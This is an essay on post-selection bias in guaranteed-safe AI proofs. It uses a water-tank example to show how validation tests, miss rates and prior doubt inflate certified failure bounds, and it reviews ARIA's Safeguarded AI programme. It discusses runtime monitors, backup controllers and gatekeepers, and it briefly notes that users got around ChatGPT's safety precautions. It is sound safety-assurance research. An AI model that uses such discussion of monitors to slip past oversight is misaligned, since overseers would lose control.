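# Post-selection bias in safety proofs that rest on a tested world model

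## World models, safety proofs and the tests that models must pass

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will cause harm with at most a stated probability. The proof requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system will act. Engineers often choose a world model because it agreed with data in a test. Post-selection bias is the error that results if they then report the proved probability as though they had not selected the model. The size of the error depends on the test, the data used in it and how many models the engineers tried.

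The main proposal for building AI on such proofs is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as a family of approaches with three components. They argue that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

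The first component is a world model, a mathematical description that gives the probabilities of what happens next for each history and action. The second is a safety specification, which states mathematically what outcomes are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which takes the world model, the specification and the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the policy violates the specification. That upper limit is the model-conditional bound, written ε.

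In the formal version of the definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The model is an ordinary probabilistic model if the set has one member, while a larger set, known as a credal set, allows for several possible distributions. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number lies in a permissible range.

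The real world is not an input to any of these functions, and only one clause of the definition connects them to it. Under that clause, the model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The definition does not specify how to establish that a given model does this.

### A proof with two states

For example, suppose a controller fills a water tank. The world model has two states, "normal" and "overflow", and overflow is the harm. Each hour the controller can fill the tank fast or slowly. In the model, fast filling causes an overflow with probability 0.01 per hour and slow filling with probability 0.0001. The specification requires no overflow within 100 hours, and the policy is to always fill slowly.

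Write p for the hourly probability and h(k) for the probability of an overflow within k hours. With no hours left, h(0) = 0. With k hours left, either the tank overflows in the next hour or it survives that hour and faces k − 1 more, so

h(k) = p + (1 − p) · h(k − 1), which gives h(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.0001 and k = 100, the result is 0.00995, so the verifier can certify ε = 0.01. For the policy of always filling fast, the result would be 63%. Realistic systems have too many states to calculate by hand, but the logic is the same. *Funded projects*, a page from ARIA, the British agency that funds much of this research, describes proof certificates as checkable arguments that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification.

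Suppose that slow filling in the real tank causes an overflow with probability 0.001 per hour. The real probability of harm over 100 hours is then 9.5%, nearly ten times ε. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the modelled tank, which differs from the real one.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have made this point, including Andrew Dickson, who wrote that its proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified representations of it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters of the proposal, concedes this but answers that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model might state only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that limit will hold as long as the limit does. For the tank, a model that allows any hourly rate up to 0.002 would be sound in the world just described,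 but the bound would be 18% instead of 1%. Data would still be needed to establish that 0.002 is high enough.

A wider range of rates would not help with a hazard that the model leaves out, such as a cracked inlet pipe. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that for vehicles and robots, too, better calibrated probabilities cannot account for a hazard that the model does not represent. They conclude that safety claims still depend on assumptions about dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions.

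Dalrymple and colleagues offer one way to extend a proof from the model to the world. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. (They call this number ε, which here denotes the proof's bound.) A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps should then satisfy it in the world with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. If the proof itself leaves a risk of ε, the risk in the world is at most ε + 1 − (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the tank's risk rises from 1% to 10.5%. Calculating this bound requires a value for δ, and a validation test is the obvious place to look for one.

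### What a validation test measures

A validation test is a statistical test of whether data are consistent with the model. Engineers run it before they use the model in the proof. For the tank, they might run slow filling on a test rig for 500 hours, emptying the tank after any overflow, and reject the model if the tank overflows even once.

Such a test can reject a correct model or pass a wrong one. If the model is correct, the rig will still produce at least one overflow with probability 1 − 0.9999^500, or 4.9%. This is the false-alarm level, α, the largest probability with which the test rejects a correct model. If the real rate is 0.001, the rig will run for 500 hours without an overflow with probability 0.999^500, or 61%. This is the miss rate, β, the probability that the test passes a particular wrong model. The test's power is 1 − β, here 39%.

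A test has one false-alarm level, but its miss rate depends on how the model is wrong. If the real rate were 0.01, the test would pass the tank model less than 1% of the time, so it seldom misses gross errors. Moderate errors are more of a problem because they are hard to detect in 500 hours and still large enough to invalidate a 1% guarantee.

A longer test helps, but less so if the rule stays the same, because a correct model then fails more often. To bring the miss rate at 0.001 down to 5%, the rig must run for about 3,000 hours without an overflow, and a correct model would fail that test 26% of the time. With 10,000 hours and a rule that rejects at four or more overflows, both errors fall to 2% or less. That test would take almost fourteen months of running, even though the tank has only one unknown number.

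The argument above needed δ, which describes how far the model departs from the world. α and β are instead probabilities of a test result, given that the model is right or that it is wrong in a stated way. Passing at the 5% level therefore does not mean that the model is at most 5% likely to be wrong.

A confidence level comes closer, because it describes a procedure that turns data into a bound on the unknown rate. After 500 hours without an overflow, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hourly rate is about 0.006, since any higher rate would have produced at least one overflow in more than 95% of such runs. If the procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, the bound would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time, but that is not the probability that this one bound is correct. An hourly rate of 0.006 would mean a 45% chance of overflow in 100 hours, so the data on which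 the model passed its test are also compatible with a risk about 45 times ε.

Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. On the simplest assumptions, that bound holds with 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles.

All these figures assume that the data are independent in two ways. The hours must be independent of each other; 500 hours on one new pump in one mild month may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent hours. The test data must also be independent of whatever the engineers used to build the model. If they chose the figure 0.0001 after looking at the same 500 quiet hours, the model could hardly have failed. The figures also assume that the world will keep behaving as it did during the test.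 Dalrymple and colleagues note that the million-mile inference might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars as they got used to them.

### From candidate models to a monitored system

In the simplest case, developers test a single model once. In practice, they take a model through more stages before using it in a proof, and at almost every stage they can use data to choose the model.

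| Stage | What happens | Do data choose the model here? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Engineers or learning algorithms produce candidate models | Yes: data set the parameters and often the structure |
| Testing | Each candidate undergoes a validation test | Yes: rejected candidates drop out |
| Repair | Engineers alter a rejected candidate and test it again | Yes: the misfit guides the alteration |
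| Choosing a survivor | One model that passed goes forward | Yes, if the best fit wins |
| Proof | The verifier computes ε | No |
| Operation | A runtime monitor goes on testing the model | Yes: an alarm ends the model's use |

World models differ in how much data shapes them when they are built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At Level 2, the model is machine-learned, and its builders check whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. At Level 4, proofs connect the model to the laws of physics, so less of it depends on data, though facts about initial conditions must still come from measurement.

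*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis for the programme of the same name that ARIA launched in 2024, proposed AI systems that would conjecture mathematical models from data alone and human teams that would audit the results. It also proposed tools that suggest patches to make the data themselves "consistent and plausible". Such patches are sensible for a faulty sensor log, but they can also delete the odd readings that would have led a test to reject the model, so data cleaning should also count as a point of selection.

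A surviving model is a candidate that the validation test did not reject. When several survive, engineers may choose the one that best fits the data, the one that makes the proof succeed, or the one with the smallest ε. The last two criteria add no new data, yet they favour models that understate the danger.

Advocates of guaranteed safety have their most definite plans for the last stage. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so they also call for a trustworthy backup system that brings the car to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more restricted specification and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. They would also limit some deployments to a fixed period, after which the system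 shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

The 2024 thesis describes a slightly different trigger, in which the system switches to a backup policy when verification of the high-performance policy fails. The backup gives up some performance for stronger guarantees in more situations. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a design in which the verifier must show only that the advanced controller keeps the system where a simpler controller could still recover it, not that the advanced controller is always safe. This requires a proof over a short horizon of at least two time steps.

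The same reply gives an example of a model that would need monitoring. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data, and represented the hardest part, the contact between ball and soft rubber, with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound. The reply suggests that a monitor could detect when real behavior departs from the model and hand over to a backup controller. The suggestion does not by itself quantify the harm that could occur before the monitor detected the mismatch.

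### ARIA's programme after its change of course

Safeguarded AI was meant to show that this kind of architecture could work in settings such as electricity grids and supply chains. Its centrepiece was a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system act only within proven limits. The programme changed direction in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed capabilities without special funding. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed.

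A new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann reports that £18m meant for fine-tuning AI models went to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's overview page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a total budget of £59m, and Ammann is now its director and Dalrymple its technical advisor. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

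The move to cybersecurity reduces the role of statistical testing. A proof about software relies largely on the rules of a programming language and on assumptions about what an attacker can do, and few of these are rates estimated from a sample. The model can still differ from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Statistical testing becomes central once the system has to deal with weather, demand or people. Ammann still hopes to extend the approach to such systems as the tools mature, and describes combining a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers the behaviour of the whole.

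### The question for a tested model

Such a certificate would have to settle whether ε still holds in the real world once a test has filtered the model and, if not, how far it must rise. In the water tank example, the proof gives ε = 0.01 and the model passed the 500-hour test. If the real hourly rate is 0.0001, the model had a 95% chance of passing, and the stated bound holds. If the real rate is 0.001, the model still had a 61% chance of passing, but the risk is nearly ten times the stated bound. The operator has the same valid proof and the same clean test record in both cases.

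## Four meanings of a stated failure probability

A certificate for the water tank might give the probability of an overflow as "at most 1%". Four different claims fit those words:

1. The in-model claim: inside the world model, harm has probability at most ε.
2. The joint claim: the probability that the model passes its test and harm then follows is at most some number.
3. The conditional claim: given that the model has passed, the probability of harm is at most some number.
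4. The confidence claim: with a stated confidence over the data, the true failure rate lies below some bound.

The verifier proves the in-model claim. This is a mathematical statement about the model and doesn't depend on data, so it holds whether the model passed a hard test, failed it or was never tested, and selection does not affect it. The other three claims concern the real tank.

The joint and conditional claims are easy to confuse. Imagine thousands of identical tanks, each tested separately before use. The joint claim is about the fraction of all tested tanks that pass and then overflow, while the conditional claim is about the fraction of passing tanks that overflow. The conditional probability is therefore the joint probability divided by the probability of a pass. The two are nearly equal if almost every tank passes, but the conditional probability can be much larger if passes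 are rare.

### Correct models and wrong models

If the model is correct, the test can do little damage to the proof's bound. The probability of harm given a pass is

P(harm | pass) = P(harm and pass) / P(pass) ≤ ε / (1 − α).

The numerator cannot exceed ε, because harm together with a pass is no more likely than harm alone. The denominator is at least 1 − α, because the test rejects a correct model with probability at most α. To get a bound that holds after selection, ε is therefore multiplied by an inflation factor of at most 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.05, this maximum is 1.053, which would raise the tank's bound from 1% to 1.05%.

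The factor reaches this limit only if every harmful case is also a case in which the model passed. Suppose the inlet valve sticks in 5% of installations, and a correct model includes this fact. A stuck valve makes the installation fail its test but also prevents overflows. All overflows then happen in the other 95% of installations, where the rate is ε/0.95.

If the test data are independent of what happens in deployment, even this small correction disappears. A pass on a separate rig does not change the probability that the real tank overflows, so the bound after a pass is still exactly ε.

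Suppose instead that the model is wrong, and let h be the probability of harm in the real world. The model passes with probability β, the miss rate, so the probability that it passes and harm follows is at most β, and exactly β × h if the test data are independent of deployment. Under independence, dividing by β gives h as the probability of harm given a pass, so a very small β provides no protection once the model has passed.

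The tank's 500-hour test, followed by 100 hours of use, shows how much the figures can differ. The first row is the model's stated rate.

| True hourly rate | Model passes | Overflow in 100 hours | Pass and overflow | Overflow given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.95% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 61% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 63% | 0.42% | 63% |
| 0.05 | under 1 in 100 billion | 99.4% | under 1 in 100 billion | 99.4% |

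At a true rate of 0.01, a certificate of "at most 1%" would be true as a joint claim, but the conditional probability would be 63 times the stated limit. At a true rate of 0.05, a tank that passed would almost certainly overflow, and the joint probability is negligible only because such a tank almost never passes.

The joint claim does have an advantage, which is that it can hold for every possible rate at once. With independent hours, the probability of 500 clean test hours followed by an overflow within 100 hours of use is

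(1 − p)^500 × [1 − (1 − p)^100].

This probability is largest, at 6.7%, when p is about 0.0018. So before the test, the engineers could promise that the probability of a pass followed by an overflow is at most 6.7%, whatever the tank's true rate. A test of about 3,650 hours would lower that limit to 1%. But under this promise every rejection counts as a success, which is reasonable only if nothing is deployed after a rejection. If the engineers repair the model and test it again, each attempt adds another chance of a wrong pass.

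### Three thousand trials without a failure

The confidence claim concerns the true failure rate, and safety engineers already use it for AI components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs. The target is 99.99% confidence that the component misses a sign, without giving a warning, less than 0.2% of the time. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, a miss rate of 0.2% would mean 200 misses, but the component must have fewer than 149 to meet the target at that confidence.

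This bound covers only conditions like those in the test. For inputs outside the component's intended scope, such as foreign road signs, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails. If 0.05% of inputs fall outside the scope, the test must show a miss rate below about 0.15% instead of 0.2%.

A stricter test allows no failures. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), safety-critical software that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, must typically handle a predetermined number of random demands without failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is calculated the same way as for the tank's 500 clean hours. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.000998. A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of trials, gives 0.001.

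Suppose assessors issue a certificate with this bound after every clean run of 3,000 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 0.002 passes with probability 0.998^3000, about 0.25%, and every certificate it receives is false because its rate is above the certified bound of 0.001. A system with a true rate of 0.0005 passes 22% of the time, and every certificate it receives is true. Conditional coverage, the share of passing runs for which the bound is correct, is therefore 0% for the first system and 100% for the second, and it is not 95% for any system.

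The 95% describes the whole procedure, including the runs with failures. If the assessors reported a bound after every run, it would be about 0.0016 after one failure and 0.0021 after two. For the system with a true rate of 0.002, the bound would then be false only after runs with no failures or one failure, which make up 1.7% of all runs. The overall coverage would be 98.3%, above the stated 95%, even though the bound would be false after every run without a failure.

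More careful analysis of the same clean run cannot fix this. Every system that passes the zero-failure rule has the same record of 3,000 successes, whatever its true failure rate. Any formula must therefore give the same bound to a system that fails once in 10,000 trials and to one that fails in half of them, if both passed. For that bound to be correct at least 95% of the time given a pass, whatever the true rate, it must be at least as high as every possible rate. The only such bound is the trivial one, that the failure rate is at most 100%. If the rule instead allowed up to three failures, passing records could differ, and a system with no failures would look somewhat better than one with three.

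*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives the general principle that conditioning on a result discards the evidence it carried. It shows that if selection has used up all the data, no valid test can do better than rejecting at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data. A random procedure could also produce a "95% bound" by reporting 100% nineteen times out of twenty and 0% otherwise, but nobody could use that bound to judge a system.

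The 3,000 trials are still useful, because they stop 99.75% of systems with a rate of 0.002 and nearly all worse ones. But they cannot by themselves show that a system that passed is not one of the exceptions. To argue that it probably is not, an assessor also needs something such as a prior probability for the model or fresh data that the pass rule did not use.

Even the overall 95% requires the tests to be independent, as the tank's test hours had to be, and each test case must be as likely to come up in the test as in real operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyzes a nuclear plant's protection system and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable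 failure probability may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing, for example if its failures cluster.

### Errors per test or errors per certificate

Among 100,000 systems with a true failure rate of 0.002, about 246 would pass the zero-failure test, and all 246 certificates would be false. A regulator would record an error rate of 0.25% when counting errors per test, but 100% when counting them per certificate. Which count matters is an old dispute in metrology, statistics and drug regulation.

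Calibration laboratories test whether measuring instruments are within tolerance. In a handbook on measurement risk, NASA distinguishes the probability that an instrument is both out of tolerance and accepted (unconditional false accept risk) from the probability that an accepted instrument is out of tolerance (conditional false accept risk). The conditional risk equals the unconditional risk divided by the probability of acceptance. Articles and software that report a "false accept risk" usually mean the unconditional figure, although buyers receive only accepted instruments. NASA explains that practitioners were already used to the unconditional concept when the conditional one appeared in the late 1970s, and were reluctant to change.

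The calibration standard Z540.3, as quoted in guidance from the instrument maker Fluke, limits the probability of incorrect acceptance decisions to 2%. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether this is a share of all tests or of all acceptances. If a laboratory accepts 95% of instruments, the difference is small, because 2% of all tests is about 2.1% of acceptances. If it accepts only 20%, 2% of all tests means that 10% of accepted instruments are out of tolerance. World models for difficult environments may well be closer to the second case, since most early candidates are likely to fail a demanding test.

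International standards also use "consumer's risk" for different probabilities. In JCGM (2012), guidance from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, the "specific" consumer's risk is the probability that a particular accepted item does not conform to requirements, while the "global" risk concerns the acceptance of non-conforming items in future measurements. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, write the global risk as a joint probability. They contrast both with ISO 3534-2, where consumer's risk is a miss rate, β, the probability of accepting a batch with a given unacceptable share of defects.

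Göb and colleagues regard these risks as complementary. The miss rate is useful for designing a test, because producers and buyers usually know what share of defects would be unacceptable and can limit the chance of accepting such a batch to, say, 5% or 10%. After the inspection, they argue, the miss rate is "operationally useless", because nobody knows the batch's true share of defects. The inspector does know the test result, so the useful probability is the one that takes that result as given. The miss rate therefore suits a regulator writing the rules for validating world models, while an operator deciding whether to switch on a certified system needs the probability given the test result.

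Statisticians have a more precise version of this disagreement. Fithian and colleagues' guiding principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". In their example, researchers measure many quantities with random error and test only those whose measured value is more than one standard deviation from zero. A test at the 5% level then gives a false positive for about 16% of the tested quantities whose true value is zero. To bring this rate back to 5%, the researchers must raise the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 standard deviations.

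Error rates per certificate are also easier to combine across organisations. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* proves that if each research group limits its own error rate given selection, the whole field keeps to the same limit in the long run, without any coordination. This is useful to a regulator who receives results from many developers. However, the limit applies to the error rate among true null hypotheses that the groups chose to test, so it does not determine what share of their published findings are false.

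Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, defend the unconditional view. They argue that selection and inference are two steps of one procedure, usually carried out by the same analyst, so the analyst should control the error rate of the whole procedure. A procedure that limits the conditional error also limits the unconditional error, but the reverse is not true. The stricter conditional requirement can reduce the number of discoveries, since for every conditional procedure there is an unconditional one that makes at least as many, and often more.

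The zero-failure test is an extreme case of that tradeoff. Assessors who control only the unconditional error can issue a certificate after every clean run and will issue a false one in at most 5% of all runs, whatever the system's true failure rate, but those who insist on 95% coverage given a pass cannot issue any useful certificate from the same data. Goeman and Solari's argument is therefore a good reason to use the test, but it does not imply that 95% of the certificates issued are true.

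*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) makes a more radical objection, that correction is usually unnecessary. Researchers usually limit their inference to the data they selected and seldom mean to make a claim about everything they might have tested, so the unadjusted error rate is correct for their inference. This reasoning fits an engineer who picks one component, tests it and reports the result whatever it is. It does not fit a certificate issued only if the result is good, because the 95% is an average over all runs, including failures that never produce a certificate.

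Drug regulation shows how the error rate per test can be used to bound the error rate per approval. A drug trial tests the hypothesis that the drug does not work, so a false approval is a false positive, whereas in a validation test of a world model a false approval is a miss. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider a company that pays C for a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. The company runs the trial only if it expects at least to break even, so the probability of approval must be at least C/R. The probability that the drug is ineffective and still gets approved is at most τ, the test's false-positive level. An approved drug is therefore ineffective with probability at most τ divided by C/R, which is τR/C.

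Bates and colleagues put the cost of late-stage trials at $50 million. If approval requires one trial at the 2.5% level, their formula guarantees only that at most half of approvals are false for a drug worth $1 billion. Requiring two such trials lowers the limit to 1.25%. For a drug worth $100 billion, even two trials give no guarantee, because a company could profit from submitting drugs it expects to be useless. Their model leaves out lawsuits and insurers who refuse to pay, both of which make false approvals less attractive. Similarly, if testing a world model is cheap and permission to deploy it is valuable, a low error rate per test may not keep the share of false approvals low.

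Draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, allows both kinds of error rate. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies may calibrate a trial's success criteria to a false-positive rate, for example 2.5%, or base them directly on the probability that the drug works given the trial's data. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that designs without the traditional calibration need the agency's agreement, and that companies must justify the prior probabilities they use.

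## How much a passed test says about the model

Engineers often skip the calculation of harm given a pass and argue simply that the model passed, so the proof applies. Written out in full, the argument has five lines:

1. If the model is right, harm has probability at most ε.
2. A wrong model would probably have failed the test.
3. The model passed the test.
4. So the model is probably right.
5. So harm has probability at most about ε.

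The verifier establishes line 1 and the test record establishes line 3. Line 2 is a claim about the miss rate, β. Passing "at the 5% level" gives no information about β, because the 5% is the false-alarm level, α. A test that passed every model would also meet that level.

Line 4 requires a prior as well as lines 2 and 3. The prior is the probability, before the test, that the model is wrong. Suppose a test passes 95% of correct models and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, 2.3% of those that pass are wrong. If 90% of the candidates are wrong, 65% of those that pass the same test are wrong. Sornette, Davis and colleagues point out in *Algorithm for Model Validation* that a significance test can fail to reject a model but can never accept it. They propose treating validation as a gradual process in which each test multiplies the existing trust in the model by a factor.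 This factor depends on how well the model fitted the data and how well the test could have exposed its flaws.

Line 5 has a separate problem, because "probably" in line 4 might mean 97.7%. That would be good enough for most purposes, but the remaining 2.3% is about 23,000 times an ε of one in a million.

### When the safety argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed this last problem for catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe, X, on the condition that the argument behind it, A, is sound. The probability of X itself has two parts:

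P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. An error is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than reported than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher than one in a billion.

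One chance in a thousand of a flaw may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. They divide errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof should remove most calculation errors, but it leaves errors of theory and model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

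The main case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, which some critics feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano concluded in a safety analysis that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

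Ord and colleagues instead asked how reliable the safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the probability of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was that low. They stress that these numbers are only illustrations, and that further independent arguments could reduce the risk of error.

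The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier accelerator in the United States, had run for five years on a flawed safety argument. An influential analysis had put its risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Tegmark and Bostrom then found a flaw. The safety case relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a danger.

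### The probability of harm after a pass

For a tested world model, "sound" means that the bound ε holds in the real world. The test result changes the probability that it does. Let π be the prior probability that the model is wrong, and h the probability of harm in the real world if it is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(harm | pass) ≤ [(1 − π)(1 − α)ε + πβh] / [(1 − π)(1 − α) + πβ].

The numerator adds the probabilities of the two ways a pass can precede harm, and the denominator is the total probability of a pass. The formula assumes that the test data are independent of what happens in deployment, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

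Suppose a world model has probability π = 0.1 of being wrong before it is tested. The test rejects a right model with probability α = 0.05 and passes a wrong one with probability β = 0.2. The probability of harm is ε = 10⁻⁶ if the model is right and h = 0.01 if it is wrong. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are right, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 wrong models, 20 pass. If all 875 models that pass go into use, the wrong ones cause 0.2 expected harms and the right ones 0.000855. The average probability of harm is 0.200855/875, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the inflation factor relative to ε is about 230.

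Without the test, the probability of harm would have been 10⁻³, more than four times as high. But wrong models still account for 99.6% of the remaining risk, so improving anything else makes little difference. Each row below changes one number in the example.

| Change | Probability of harm after a pass | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 230 |
| Stronger proof: ε = 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 229,000 |
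| No false alarms: α = 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 218 |
| Better test: β = 0.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 |
| More trusted model: π = 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 |
| Less trusted model: π = 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1,740 |
| Milder error: h = 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 |

### How powerful the test must be

Suppose the engineers want an inflation factor of at most K. Solving the formula for β gives

β ≤ (1 − π)(1 − α)(K − 1)ε / [π(h − Kε)].

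With the numbers above and K = 2, the miss rate β must be at most about 0.00086. The test's power would have to rise from 80%, a common target in experimental science, to 99.91%. When ε is much smaller than h, the maximum allowed β shrinks in proportion to ε. A proof with ε = 10⁻⁹ would require a test that misses fewer than one wrong model in a million.

The length of such a test depends on h. Suppose the guarantee covers one demand on the system, such as one emergency stop. Each test trial is a demand of the same kind, and the engineers reject the model after a single harmful failure. If h is 0.01, about 700 trials are enough. If h is 0.0001, the test can miss about 9% of wrong models and still suffice, but failures are so rare that it needs about 24,000 trials. The longest test, about 39,000 trials, is needed when h is near 0.000028. Below that, fewer trials are needed. At h = 0.00001 the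 engineers need no test, because a 10% chance of such a small error raises the overall risk only to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

More trials help only if the test can detect the error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test cannot detect a wrong model's error, for example because the hazard never occurs on the test rig. Then β cannot fall below 0.01, and the inflation factor stays at about 13 however long the test runs.

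### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers seldom know h, but they can plan for the value that requires the longest test. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method for assessing safety-critical software, applies this idea to the whole prior distribution. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method then finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those compatible with these beliefs.

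*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. One of its examples is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

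To check such reasoning, Bishop and colleagues suppose that an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is below y. In the worst prior compatible with that belief, the failure probability is y with probability 1 − x, and 1 with probability x. The next demand could therefore fail with probability up to x + y − xy. If the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 1%, which is ten times worse than one in 1,000 and comes almost entirely from the expert's 1% doubt.

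Test results can reduce this doubt. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous vehicles. The unknown quantity, X, is the probability of a fatal accident per mile, and assessors state two beliefs about it:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

Here ε is the developers' safety goal, θ is the prior confidence that they have met it, and p_l is a lower limit set by hazards that software cannot remove, such as a burst tyre. After n miles without a fatality, the theorem gives the lowest possible confidence that X is below a required bound p, where p is greater than ε:

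θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior puts all its probability on two accident rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that the stated belief allows, and the rest just above p, where the claim is false but accidents are rare enough to be hard to detect.

For example, the bound p might be the human rate of 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times lower. If assessors are 90% confident that developers have met the goal, 69 million miles without a fatality justify 95% confidence in the bound. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs 275 million. No number of miles can support a bound below ε, because the assessors have stated no belief about how X is distributed in that range.

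Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving before a vehicle goes on sale. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aircraft certifiers solve a similar problem in stages. Flight tests only need to support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet, and that period then provides evidence for the next. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a car fleet whose software has a 50% prior probability of containing no relevant faults. After one year without failure, the worst-case probability of a second failure-free year is above 80%.

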